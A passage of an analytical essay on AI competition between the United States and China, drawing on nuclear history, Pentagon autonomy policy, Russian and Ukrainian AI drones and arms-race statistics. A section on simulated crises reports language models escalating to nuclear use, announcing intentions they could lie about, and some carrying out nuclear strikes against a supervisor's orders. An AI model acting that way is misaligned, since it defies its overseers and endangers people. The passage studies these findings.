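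Iran had also built an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, where an attack would be much harder. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States also attacked Fordow and two other sites. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, while the Pentagon soon put it at up to two years. Before the strikes, inspectors knew of about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Iran responded to the strikes by suspending cooperation with the inspectors, who could not confirm in the following months where the uranium was.

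Cases in which a state considered such an attack and decided against it are at least as relevant to the United States and China. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Some American officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had its own, and even Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed threatening it with atomic weapons or using them against it. President Truman rejected preventive war. America had few bombs at first, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. The CIA also thought there was more time. It considered 1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet test, which took place in August 1949.

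The Kennedy administration considered attacking China's nuclear programme, and in 1963 it sounded out Khrushchev about joint action, but he was not interested. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later. Some American officials had concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power very much.

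In both cases the United States let a nuclear advantage over a hostile rival disappear. This supports Burdette and Demelash's view that preventive war is unlikely, but gives little support to their claim that preserving a monopoly is the more dangerous motive. Two cases are too few to be conclusive, and a monopoly on AGI might seem far more valuable than America's nuclear monopoly did.

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, covers attacks on nuclear programmes that states carried out or considered between 1941 and 2000. It found that a state was more likely to attack another's programme, or consider doing so, if the two had already fought each other, if their foreign policies were far apart, and if the other state was highly autocratic. The United States and China fought each other in Korea and disagree about a great deal, so the pattern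 suggests some danger. But the targets in the study, unlike the United States and China, did not yet have nuclear weapons. Many of the attacks, such as those on German-controlled heavy water production in Norway during the Second World War, also took place in wars already under way.

Attacks have delayed some programmes, pushed others into secrecy, and occasionally done both. They worked best when the target depended on one facility that it could not easily replace. An AI programme has some very large and expensive data centres, but its owner can keep copies of the models elsewhere, and its researchers will remember what they have learned. A rich country could probably resume work in other data centres, but this would be much harder for a country with few advanced chips and no way to import more.

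The prospect of even a short delay could tempt a state to attack a rival's AI programme. If a state is six months behind and delays its rival by a year, it takes the lead. Delaying a nuclear programme by a year rarely achieved as much. But the rival would probably retaliate against the attacker's data centres, and it would have strong reasons to hide its next project and refuse inspections.

### How a leading state could reassure its rivals

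Patell and Guest ask what the United States could do if others feared that its AI would give it a decisive strategic advantage. To protect the country from a preventive war, they propose a strategy of restraint, in which the United States would convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it could. There is some precedent for this in the Cold War, when Washington at times designed its nuclear forces to keep relations with the Soviet Union stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

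A promise is easy to make, so the state also has to do something that would make little sense if it were lying. International relations scholars call this a costly signal. Patell and Guest consider four kinds.

| Signal | When the state bears the cost | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty | A dominant state may not care about its reputation |
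| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Spending on a troop mobilisation | An aggressive state would pay too, to gain time |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad | An aggressive state would pay too, to gain time |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it can recover the cost by keeping its promise | Assets that it forfeits if it breaks its promise | The assets might have to be enormous |

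The examples of troops and bases come from research on how states show they are willing to fight, and such signals work less well for showing restraint. Both an aggressive and a peaceful government would want to avoid a preventive war, but the aggressive one has more to gain from avoiding it because it expects to dominate everyone afterwards. It will therefore accept any loss that a peaceful government would accept to avoid one.

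Forfeitable assets are more promising because they change what the state wants to do later. Suppose an aggressive government values domination at 100 and would lose reputation worth 10 by breaking its promise. It would keep the promise only if it also stood to lose assets worth more than 90. A peaceful government would risk little by depositing the same assets, since it would expect to get them all back.

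A large shift in power could ruin this arrangement. If AI made the economy grow enormously, a deposit that seems huge today could become trivial. Other states might also be too weak to punish a government that broke its word, and American voters might not want to punish their own government for breaking a promise to an adversary.

Intentions can also change, even without an election. Officials who have never held overwhelming power cannot be sure how they would use it, and rivals may assume the worst. Regular diplomacy could help a little by giving rivals fresh evidence of what the current government wants, though it provides less evidence about the next one.

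The United States could go further and remove its own ability to dominate, a step Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. Developers could build AI systems that lacked the most threatening abilities, or that refused to help attack another country's sovereignty even if the president asked. If rivals could be certain of this, they would no longer need to worry about a change of government.

With today's technology, rivals could not be certain that a state's AI would refuse to design weapons. Users regularly get AI systems to do things that their developers tried to prevent. Rivals would also face all the difficulties of inspecting both known and secret systems. Even an AI that refused to design weapons could do general scientific work that led to new ones. The guarantee would also have to hold when one AI helped to build the next. A method that fixed an AI's behaviour so firmly could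 make the AI's mistakes harder to correct, and somebody could use it to lock in much worse principles.

Rivals are easier to reassure if they are unsure about the danger. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 40% chance that AI could bring a decisive strategic advantage. If it could, Beijing sees a 50% chance that the United States would gain that advantage first, and a 50% chance that it would then use it to threaten China's survival. The overall chance of disaster is then 10%. If American restraint lowered the chance of the United States using its advantage this way from 50% to 20%, the overall chance would fall to 4%.

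If a preventive attack would remove this danger but carried a 5% risk of an equally terrible nuclear war, that change would make waiting the better choice. The promise might not have to last for ever, because China could expect to catch up. But a government that decided not to attack would still want to catch up quickly, and might deploy its own systems before they were ready.

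## Deploying first for fear of being second

A government that fears a rival's AI but does not dare attack it may rush to deploy its own systems. Suppose an army has built an AI system that decides which incoming aircraft its missiles should shoot down. A disastrous failure could resemble those of American Patriot batteries in Iraq in 2003, which shot down a British and an American jet and killed three airmen. If the army fields the system now, there is a 20% chance of a disastrous failure, which would do it 100 units of harm. A year of testing would cut the chance to 5%, but if the rival fields a similar system during that year, being second will do the army 60 units of harm.

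Fielding the system now costs 20 on average, assuming that it puts the army first. Waiting costs 5 on average in failures, plus 60 times the probability, q, that the rival fields first. The army therefore does better to field now if:

5 + 60q > 20, or q > 25%

The threshold is the loss that testing would prevent (15) divided by the loss from being second (60), so it varies greatly between systems. In each row below, testing cuts the chance of failure from 20% to 5%.

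| System | Cost of a failure | Cost of being second | Field now if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air defence, as above | 100 | 60 | 25% |
| Air defence, if being first brings little | 100 | 20 | 75% |
| A cheap attack drone whose failures mostly harm others | 4 | 60 | 1% |
| A decisive AI system, if defeat seems as bad as a failure | 100 | 100 | 15% |

### How secrecy and alarm raise the estimate

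The army has to estimate q from what it can see, and if the rival is secretive, finding no preparations is only weak evidence that there are none. Suppose the army's analysts first put q at 40%, because they know the rival has the engineers and the money. If their spies would have only a 20% chance of noticing preparations, finding none lowers q only to about 35%, and the army fields its system now.

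An alarming report can do the same. Suppose the analysts initially put q, the probability that the rival is about to field its system, at 15%. They then hear of unusual test flights, which are three times as likely if the rival is about to field the system as if it is not. They should raise q to about 35%, which still means that the rival is probably not about to field it.

The rival may also deploy out of fear. Suppose there is a 15% chance that it has already decided to field its system. If it has not, there is a 15% chance that it will do so anyway because it is afraid of being second. The total chance that the rival will field its system is then about 28%, which is enough to make the army hurry. The rival may notice the army's preparations and raise its own estimate of the chance that the army will deploy. Thomas Schelling described a similar spiral in the fear of surprise attack.

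### When the system might be decisive

A government might use an AI system at once to shut rivals out if it expects the system to bring a decisive strategic advantage. The system might find flaws in rivals' networks faster than they could repair them, or speed up research until nobody else could catch up. If it did not do what the government intended, there might be no chance to correct the mistake, whereas an army can ground a drone that turns out to be faulty.

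Haydn Belfield, an AI policy researcher, calls the other side's position the "rival AI deployment problem". A state has convincing evidence, with a probability above 75%, that a rival will be able to deploy advanced AI within two years, and it fears for its values or interests. It could accept the deployment, much as the Soviet Union accepted its own end without a major war. It could also threaten sanctions, sabotage or force, or negotiate an agreement with the rival before deployment.

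Belfield thinks an agreement may be the least bad choice. Acceptance lets the rival decide alone how carefully to test its AI and what to use it for, and threats could lead to war. Under the two main clauses of his agreement, nobody would deploy a system until they could prove it was aligned, and the states would settle in advance what it was for. They could probably agree on medical research or clean energy quite easily, but fundamental physics would be harder because it could lead to new weapons.

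The deploying state would also have to convince others that it was keeping its word. Belfield suggests controls modelled on the locks on nuclear weapons, so that each state would need the other's permission to start certain work. He is unsure whether these would be enough.

His list leaves out the possibility that the threatened state responds by deploying its own system first, whether or not the system is ready. Even if only half of his 75% falls within the first year, q is well above the 15% in the table. An agreement would therefore have to restrain the state that is behind as well as the one that is ahead.

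Belfield assumes a single, sudden breakthrough because it makes the choices clearer, although he finds gradual progress more plausible. If progress is gradual, there may be no obvious deployment to negotiate about, and being second would be less of a disadvantage. He also assumes that the state knows how far its rival has got, which secrecy makes unlikely.

There is no public evidence that any government has tried to shut out its rivals in this way. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration has instead held back several unreleased models. The administration has been less willing to delay military AI.

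### Haste at the Pentagon

In the Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January (Department of War, 2026), Pete Hegseth listed testing and certification among the "blockers" that his officials must eliminate. He gave a "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly, the power to waive any requirement not set by law. He also wants the armed forces to have the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and projects must report monthly on how fast they deploy. One of the seven leading projects will develop AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it).

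Hegseth also wrote that the United States is ahead. A comfortable lead ought to lower q and leave more time for testing. So either he does not think the lead is comfortable, or he has reasons to hurry other than fear of being second.

The fear is plainer in the targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, quotes the doctrine's warning that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine describes a shift from people initiating actions, as they do now, to AI initiating them while people monitor it. It also includes a warning against relying too much on AI. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a person is always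 involved in critical operational decisions.

The official's statement describes current practice, which the rules do not guarantee. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but this does not necessarily mean that a person approves each attack. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 version also lets the deputy secretary waive most of the senior review of a new weapon "in cases of urgent military need". Intelligence that China was about to field a similar weapon would be an obvious reason to grant a waiver.

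On 5 June Donald Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Senator Ruben Gallego's office says one of Trump's aims was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week after Trump set the deadline, Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask what would protect American troops if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. Meanwhile the Senate Armed Services Committee has put the human judgement requirement into its draft defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

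In September Hegseth ordered faster approval of weapons that shoot down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders must now weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using such a weapon, essentially the same calculation as in the air defence example. If tests point to a low or manageable risk, officials will give temporary approval while they complete the paperwork. This may be a reasonable compromise between fielding now and waiting a year, if testing does continue.

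Two days later he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, as The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) reports. The command is due to begin operating on 1 October 2027, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The Army also wants autonomous artillery and combat vehicles by fiscal year 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. These plans increase the pressure to hurry, but they do not prove that the Pentagon has fielded any weapon before it was ready.

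### China

Much less is public about Chinese military AI. In its 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government wrote that "intelligent" warfare was on the horizon, and in September 2025 its army paraded uncrewed aircraft, submarines and ground vehicles through Beijing. Observers cannot tell from a parade how much the vehicles' software decides. China's promise to keep people in control covers only nuclear weapons.

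American officials therefore have to estimate q with little evidence, and secrecy tends to keep their estimates high. Chinese planners have more evidence because Hegseth's strategy is public. Its order to deploy new models within 30 days gives them good reason to expect the Americans to be first.

### Russia, Ukraine and the Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One crashed into a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian investigators and officers believe that people had programmed the drone to fly to the station and then choose its exact target without them. They think the target was most likely propane tanks, which its software had been trained to recognise (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, New York Times).

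Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drone was one of about six flying together, none of which sent radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Each had a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Investigators could read its unencrypted contents, which included images of the terrain for navigation and code that showed what kinds of target the drone could recognise.

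Nvidia confirmed the type of computer from photographs that reporters took of two other drones. The Times did not show wreckage from the drone that killed the three people, and the analysis of the code comes from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia. There is strong evidence that Russia is attacking cities with drones that no pilot can control in flight, but it is less certain what the drone that killed the three people was aiming at when it hit the wall.

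It is also debatable whether the drone fits the Geneva talks' definition of an autonomous weapon, because it was to select a tank by itself but people had already selected the petrol station.

Ukraine has weapons of the same kind. *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, the country's former defence minister, said Ukrainian forces had tested, in strikes on occupied Crimea, a drone that chooses its own targets, but had not mass-produced it. Meduza found no reports of deaths from those strikes. In Komersant's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets*, a Ukrainian developer claims that fully autonomous drones took part in combat tests near Bakhmut about two years earlier.

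People still make the main decision in most Ukrainian systems. Online.UA's *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already capable of autonomously shooting down Russian fighters* reports that one system automates 95% of the work of intercepting Russia's Shahed attack drones, but an operator selects the target and gives the order to destroy it. In both the Ukrainian and Russian armies, AI usually takes over only in the last stage of an attack, after a pilot has chosen the target.

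Ukraine and Russia want drones that need no pilot partly for fear of being second. Fedorov, then Ukraine's first deputy prime minister, said that the country must field AI drones in large numbers quickly or risk defeat, according to a New York Times text reposted as *Ukranian Drones*. More immediately, both armies need a way around enemy jamming, which cuts the link between drone and pilot, and Russia has reportedly formed a unit called Rubicon to hunt Ukrainian drone operators, according to RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield*. Ukraine would therefore want pilotless drones even if Russia had none.

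### Two Cold War precedents

In the 1960s the Soviet Union began building missile defences around Moscow, and American planners feared that it would extend them to the whole country. The United States responded by developing missiles that carried several warheads that could each hit a different target. In April 1970 the Senate voted by 72 to 6 to urge both countries to suspend such weapons, but the Air Force began deploying them that June. The treaty of 1972 restricted missile defences, which removed the main reason for the new missiles, but the United States kept deploying them.

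The Soviet Union followed about five years behind. Its missiles were larger, and some carried ten warheads. Putting several warheads on each missile made striking first more attractive for both sides. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would use up its whole force to destroy half of the other side's. With ten, it could threaten all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles.

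Henry Kissinger, national security adviser when the United States began deploying missiles with multiple warheads, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences more carefully. By the late 1970s American officials were worried about their own silos. Fujimoto and Benz count multiple warheads among the developments that made deterrence unstable and eventually led to arms control. The missiles worked well, so more testing would not have helped. The United States had taken too little account of what would happen when the Soviet Union had them too.

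In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders feared instead that American missiles could kill them before they could order retaliation. Their engineers built a semi-automatic launch system called Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. The leaders could switch it on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it lost contact with the military command, launch authority passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the remaining missiles.

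The Soviet leadership considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter and rejected it. Valery Yarynich, an officer who had worked on Perimeter, later argued that the system made nuclear war less likely, because leaders who were sure of retaliation did not have to launch on an uncertain warning. But the government kept Perimeter secret, so the system could not deter an American attack.

Soviet warning satellites are a clearer case of haste. The armed forces put the satellites into service in 1982 while the system was still unreliable. In September 1983 it warned of five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged this a false alarm, which had been triggered by sunlight reflecting off clouds.

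### AI models in simulated crises

An officer in Petrov's position might one day get advice from a language model. Researchers have tested what such models recommend, beginning with *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024). In that study, five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, led invented nations while another model described the results of their decisions. Their options ranged from trade deals to nuclear attack. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, even in a scenario that began without a conflict. Most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions, though peaceful actions were more common.

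In 2025 Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including GPT-4o and o1. According to Fujimoto and Benz's summary of the results, models that reasoned better were no safer, and some carried out nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three AI models against each other and against copies of themselves in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they intended to do, and could lie.

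| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident that Payne had built into the simulation escalated an already extreme choice. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

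Payne's results on deadlines bear most directly on the fear of being second. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in all games with one. Payne cautions that other features of the scenarios with deadlines may have contributed. Still, a model that holds back in ordinary tests could behave very differently when waiting appears to mean defeat.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), the latest and largest test, found far less nuclear use than earlier tests. It put 151 scenarios to eight American and Chinese models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, models advised a real nuclear-armed state and chose from five options. The share of answers choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM), but actual use stayed below 2% for every model. Threats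 and use together averaged 31% when models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States.

The set-up probably explains much of the difference from Payne's results. His models played many turns against a rival and tried to win, whereas these models gave one piece of advice at a time. Neither figure reliably predicts what a model would recommend in a real crisis.

Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, changing the order of the options each time. On average, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. When the researchers added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike, much as a frightened government probably would, DeepSeek's rate of nuclear choices rose by 8 percentage points, and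 those of GPT-5.2 and GLM rose by about 4.

The test did not compare the models with human advisers, although an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues found models more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. All the questions were in English, and the fixed options left out choices such as conditional negotiation. Developers have since released much stronger models. Results for one version may not hold for the next, which is also a practical problem for the Pentagon because Hegseth's 30-day target leaves little time to repeat the tests.

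### Would armies really use weapons they cannot trust?

Armed forces have good reason to avoid unreliable weapons, because a gun that jams or a drone that attacks its own side gets soldiers killed. Officers who remember such failures tend to demand more testing. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), relaying the Associated Press, reported that in May 2026 Frank Bradley, who leads American special operations forces, insisted on confidence in human control before AI took part in lethal operations. Even in Ukraine, where the pressure is greatest, progress has been slower than publicity suggests. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found in June 2025 that AI drones still generally needed an operator for tasks such as identifying targets.

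This caution depends on who suffers when the weapon fails. The Zaporizhzhia drone missed the petrol station, but Russia lost only a cheap aircraft, and the people who died were Ukrainians. An army can test weapons like that by using them against the enemy. In the third row of the table, where the army loses only 4 from a failure, it fields the drone if it thinks the chance of being second is more than 1%. International law and public opinion can increase the consequences for a state that kills civilians, but they have not stopped Russia from attacking Ukrainian cities with other weapons.

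Being first has also brought less than governments hoped. Germany's chlorine attack at Ypres gave it a lead of a few months. Britain first sent tanks into battle in September 1916, with only 49 on the Somme. About a third broke down or got stuck before reaching the starting line, and the attack revealed the secret without winning the battle. Early use can also reveal the design to the enemy, as happened with Russia's unencrypted drone computers. A government that remembered such cases might put the loss from being second at 20 instead of 60, and would then keep testing unless it thought the rival had more than a 75% chance of fielding first.

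These objections are fairly convincing for expensive weapons in peacetime, but weaker for cheap drones in a war. A government that expects an intelligence explosion may not accept them either, because it believes this lead, unlike the earlier ones, would last. Such a government might still wait if it took the danger of losing control seriously enough. If it thought a failure would be seven times as bad as coming second, it would do better to finish the year of testing even if it were certain its rival would deploy first.

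## What past arms races say about how likely each course is

Earlier rivalries give a starting point for judging what states will do with AI. That starting point is a base rate, the share of comparable past cases that ended in a particular way. For example, a car insurer that knows only that a new customer is 19 starts with the share of 19-year-old drivers who crashed last year, then raises the price if it learns that he delivers pizzas at night.

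The choice of what to count as a case can affect the estimate more than the adjustments do. Suppose seven arms races between two states each ended peacefully, and an eighth, between two alliances of three states each, ended in war. Counting races gives a base rate of one war in eight, or 12.5%. Counting pairs of states gives nine pairs at war out of 16, or 56%, because each state in one alliance fought all three in the other.

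The more closely past rivalries resemble the one between the United States and China, the fewer of them there tend to be. Only a handful have involved two nuclear-armed states, as this one does. Records going back to 1816 include hundreds of disputes, but many are less comparable because they date from when armies still used cavalry.

### What happened to disputes after an arms race

The best-known count, in Wallace's *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), covers 99 serious disputes between major powers. For each dispute, Wallace multiplied the rates at which the two states' military spending had been growing. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race by this measure, 23 became wars, compared with three of the other 71.

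Critics found several problems with Wallace's work. Two states whose spending each grew by 10% would score 100, but so would a pair in which one state's spending grew by 50% and the other's by 2%, which is hardly an arms race. Other researchers could not reproduce his scores. He had also counted each world war as many separate wars between pairs of states, and these made up most of the wars in his data.

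In *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look* (1983), Diehl recoded the disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970, which removed most of the difference in how often disputes became wars with and without an arms race. Arms races preceded only 13 of his 86 disputes. Three of those 13 (23%) became wars, compared with 12% of the other disputes. With one war fewer, the 23% would have been 15%.

In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), Susan Sample tried to settle the argument by combining the rival measures of arms races with the rival lists of disputes. In every combination she used, disputes were more likely to become wars after an arms race. Leaving out the contested pairs from the world wars made little difference.

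| Study | Wars among disputes that followed an arms race | Wars among other disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, one of several samples | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Of Sample's 53 disputes that followed an arms race, 14 became wars. If arms races had made no difference, about six would have. A gap that large would arise by chance about three times in 10,000. Newer data on 2,324 confrontations between rival states give similar shares, 21% with an arms race and 8% without. So about three-quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race still ended without a war.

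All these counts start from disputes, so they leave out any arms race that frightened both sides out of a confrontation. This could make arms races look more dangerous than they are. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) therefore identified arms races between rivals from 1816 to 1993 whether or not a dispute followed. It found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely, and it found no sign of deterrence.

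### Does the racing cause the wars?

Hostile states may arm and fight for the same underlying reason, such as a disputed border, so arms races could be associated with war without causing it. Similarly, people who take cough medicine cough more than other people, but the medicine does not cause the cough.

Sample found that about 26% of racing pairs of states went to war, compared with 8% of the rest. Hostility between states could produce those shares even if racing caused no wars. Suppose that 100 hostile pairs each have a 30% chance of war and 100 friendlier pairs each have a 3% chance, whether or not they race. If 80 of the hostile pairs and 15 of the friendlier ones race, the expected shares are the same as Sample's.

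Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) replied to Sample in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* that researchers still had to find out whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious. Some later work supports the idea of a common cause. Toby Rider's *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* found that states are most likely to race when they are competing over something important and are unsure about each other. Either condition could also lead to war. Gibler and his colleagues tried to control for existing hostility and still found a link, but no statistical adjustment can capture everything that makes two governments distrust each other.

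An arms race can also be a result of approaching war rather than its cause, because a government that expects or plans a war will arm for it. Germany rearmed in the 1930s because Hitler intended to expand. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* describes how the peacemakers of 1919 blamed the First World War on armaments and made disarmament an aim of the League of Nations. After the Second World War, it seemed instead that Britain, France and the United States had armed too little.

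Glaser, in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, suggests it is more useful to ask whether arming was the best way for a state to protect itself. France had good reason to arm against Hitler even if doing so made war more likely. An arms race does avoidable harm when a state would have been safer without it. An American sprint to superintelligence might do this kind of harm if China was not racing.

More recent evidence is less alarming. *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) compared military spending and armed conflict in 161 countries over 75 years. Higher spending did not make conflict more likely in the next two or three years. A 12% increase was associated with about a 2% lower risk of conflict ten years later, for example 25.5% instead of 26%. States that expect war tend to spend more, which should make spending look more dangerous than it is, so these results probably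 don't understate the danger.

However, these were mostly civil wars, and ordinary budget increases are not arms races. When Benmelech and Monteiro looked only at direct conflict between two states, they found no clear effect. The type of government also mattered. The same 12% increase went with a 3.6% lower risk in democracies but a slightly higher one in autocracies. Wars also killed more people when spending was higher.

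Any estimate for the United States and China needs a large adjustment for nuclear weapons, since Sample's later research suggests that they make arms races less dangerous. Suppose a serious dispute over Taiwan would have a 2% chance of becoming a war without an arms race. In Sample's figures, the odds of war were about four times as high after an arms race, which would raise that chance to about 7%. If arms races are only a symptom of hostility, the chance would stay at 2%.

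### Britain and Germany at sea

Germany began building a large battle fleet in 1898. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz hoped to make it strong enough that Britain would not risk a fight. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, which was faster and better armed than any earlier battleship. It made older battleships obsolete, including the many that had kept Britain ahead, and gave Germany a chance to catch up.

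The race was at its worst in 1909. The British Admiralty feared that Germany was secretly speeding up construction and might have 17 or even 21 of the new ships by the spring of 1912, though Germany turned out to have nine. Crowds demanded eight more British ships, and the government ordered them.

By then the race was slowing. Germany had started building four large ships a year from 1908 to 1911, but now needed the money for its army and cut the number to two or three. Talks on a naval agreement failed in February 1912 because Germany wanted a promise that Britain would stay neutral in a European war. A year later Tirpitz accepted a ratio of 16 British battleships to 10 German ones anyway. Britain had outbuilt Germany, and the two governments were getting on somewhat better.

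Britain and Germany were at war by August 1914. The crisis began with the murder of the Austrian archduke and spread through the alliances of the continental powers, and Britain entered the war after Germany invaded Belgium. The naval race had pushed Britain towards France and Russia, which probably made it more willing to fight beside them, though the race was not the immediate cause of the war.

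The race on land continued until war began in 1914. Stevenson's *Land Armaments in Europe, 1860-1914* compares three build-ups, two of which ended in war. The build-up of 1866 to 1870 ended in the Franco-Prussian War and that of 1910 to 1914 in the First World War, while that of 1887 to 1893 did not lead to a war between the great powers. Before 1914, German generals expected Russia's growing army to be too strong for them by about 1917, and some wanted to fight sooner, which is another example of the commitment problem. A researcher can therefore count the First World War as the result of an arms race when studying the armies, or as a war that came after a race had faded when studying the navies.

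The naval race also suggests a possible outcome outside the three courses, in which one side falls behind, finds something more urgent to spend its money on, and stops trying to catch up even though it has signed no agreement.

### The United States and the Soviet Union

Early attempts to control nuclear weapons failed. In 1946 the United States proposed to put atomic energy under an international authority, but it would have kept its own bombs until an inspection system was working. The Soviet Union, which had no bombs yet, refused and tested its first in 1949.

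The United States and the Soviet Union did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972, 23 years after the first Soviet nuclear test. By then the Soviet Union had roughly caught up, so a freeze would no longer leave it behind, and each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, without inspectors. The agreement did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. The American stockpile had already peaked at about 31,000 warheads, but the Soviet stockpile grew to about 40,000 in the mid-1980s. Large cuts began only as the Cold War was ending.

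The scare of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 produced quicker results. Within a year, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a direct communications link and banned nuclear tests above ground and under water, but they went on building missiles for years. An AI accident might lead to similar modest steps, but probably not to a halt to the race.

The rivalry never became a nuclear war, but that is weak evidence that the risk was low. If the risk had been 2% a year, there would still have been a 40% chance of 45 years without one.

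### Counting the three courses

Nobody has a good count of how often rivals agree to limits, because nobody has listed all the occasions when they could have. A short list of arms races since the 1880s gives a rough idea. Argentina and Chile agreed to limit their navies in 1902, the five main naval powers did so in 1922, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles in 1972. Britain and Germany reached no agreement before 1914, and neither did the continental powers that were expanding their armies, or the naval powers that began building again in the late 1930s. India and Pakistan have not agreed to limit their nuclear arsenals, and neither have the United States and China.

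That is three agreements in eight races, or three in six excluding the two still going on. All three limited ships or missiles that a rival could see and count. The quickest came about six years after the United States began a huge naval programme in 1916. Even an agreement reached that quickly would come too late if AI changed the balance of power in two years.

India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of them every year since 1992. This is an encouraging precedent for Mazarr's proposal that states promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The agreement requires neither side to give up a weapon, which may be why it has lasted through several armed clashes.

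Cheating is easier to count, but the total again depends on which cases are included. Seven agreements restricted the arms of great powers that distrusted one another: the Treaty of Versailles, the interwar naval treaties, the 1972 missile freeze, the missile defence treaty of the same year, the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and New START. Germany, the Soviet Union and Russia secretly committed serious violations of three of them. The total is four if it includes a large Soviet radar station that violated the missile defence treaty, but satellites spotted the station during construction.

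By contrast, Baker counts seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while inside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, less than 4% of its roughly 190 members. Most members never wanted a bomb or could not have built one, so the figure for the great powers is a better guide to the United States and China. Both counts leave out undiscovered cheating.

No state has openly attacked a nuclear-armed rival's weapons programme in peacetime to stop it from advancing. The Soviet Union came close in 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test, when the two countries were fighting on their border. Soviet officials sounded out foreign governments about how they would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union never carried one out.

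There are few cases to learn from. Even if each such rivalry had a one in three chance of leading to an attack, there would be a 13% chance of seeing none in five. Covert action does have precedents. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists American cyber sabotage of North Korea's nuclear programme among its examples, but notes that most past sabotage took place in wartime. War can also weaken the taboo on open attacks. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed or damaged Russian bombers of types that can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons.

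| Course | Rough count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals agree to limits on numbers | 3 of 8 arms races | A short list that other people would draw up differently |
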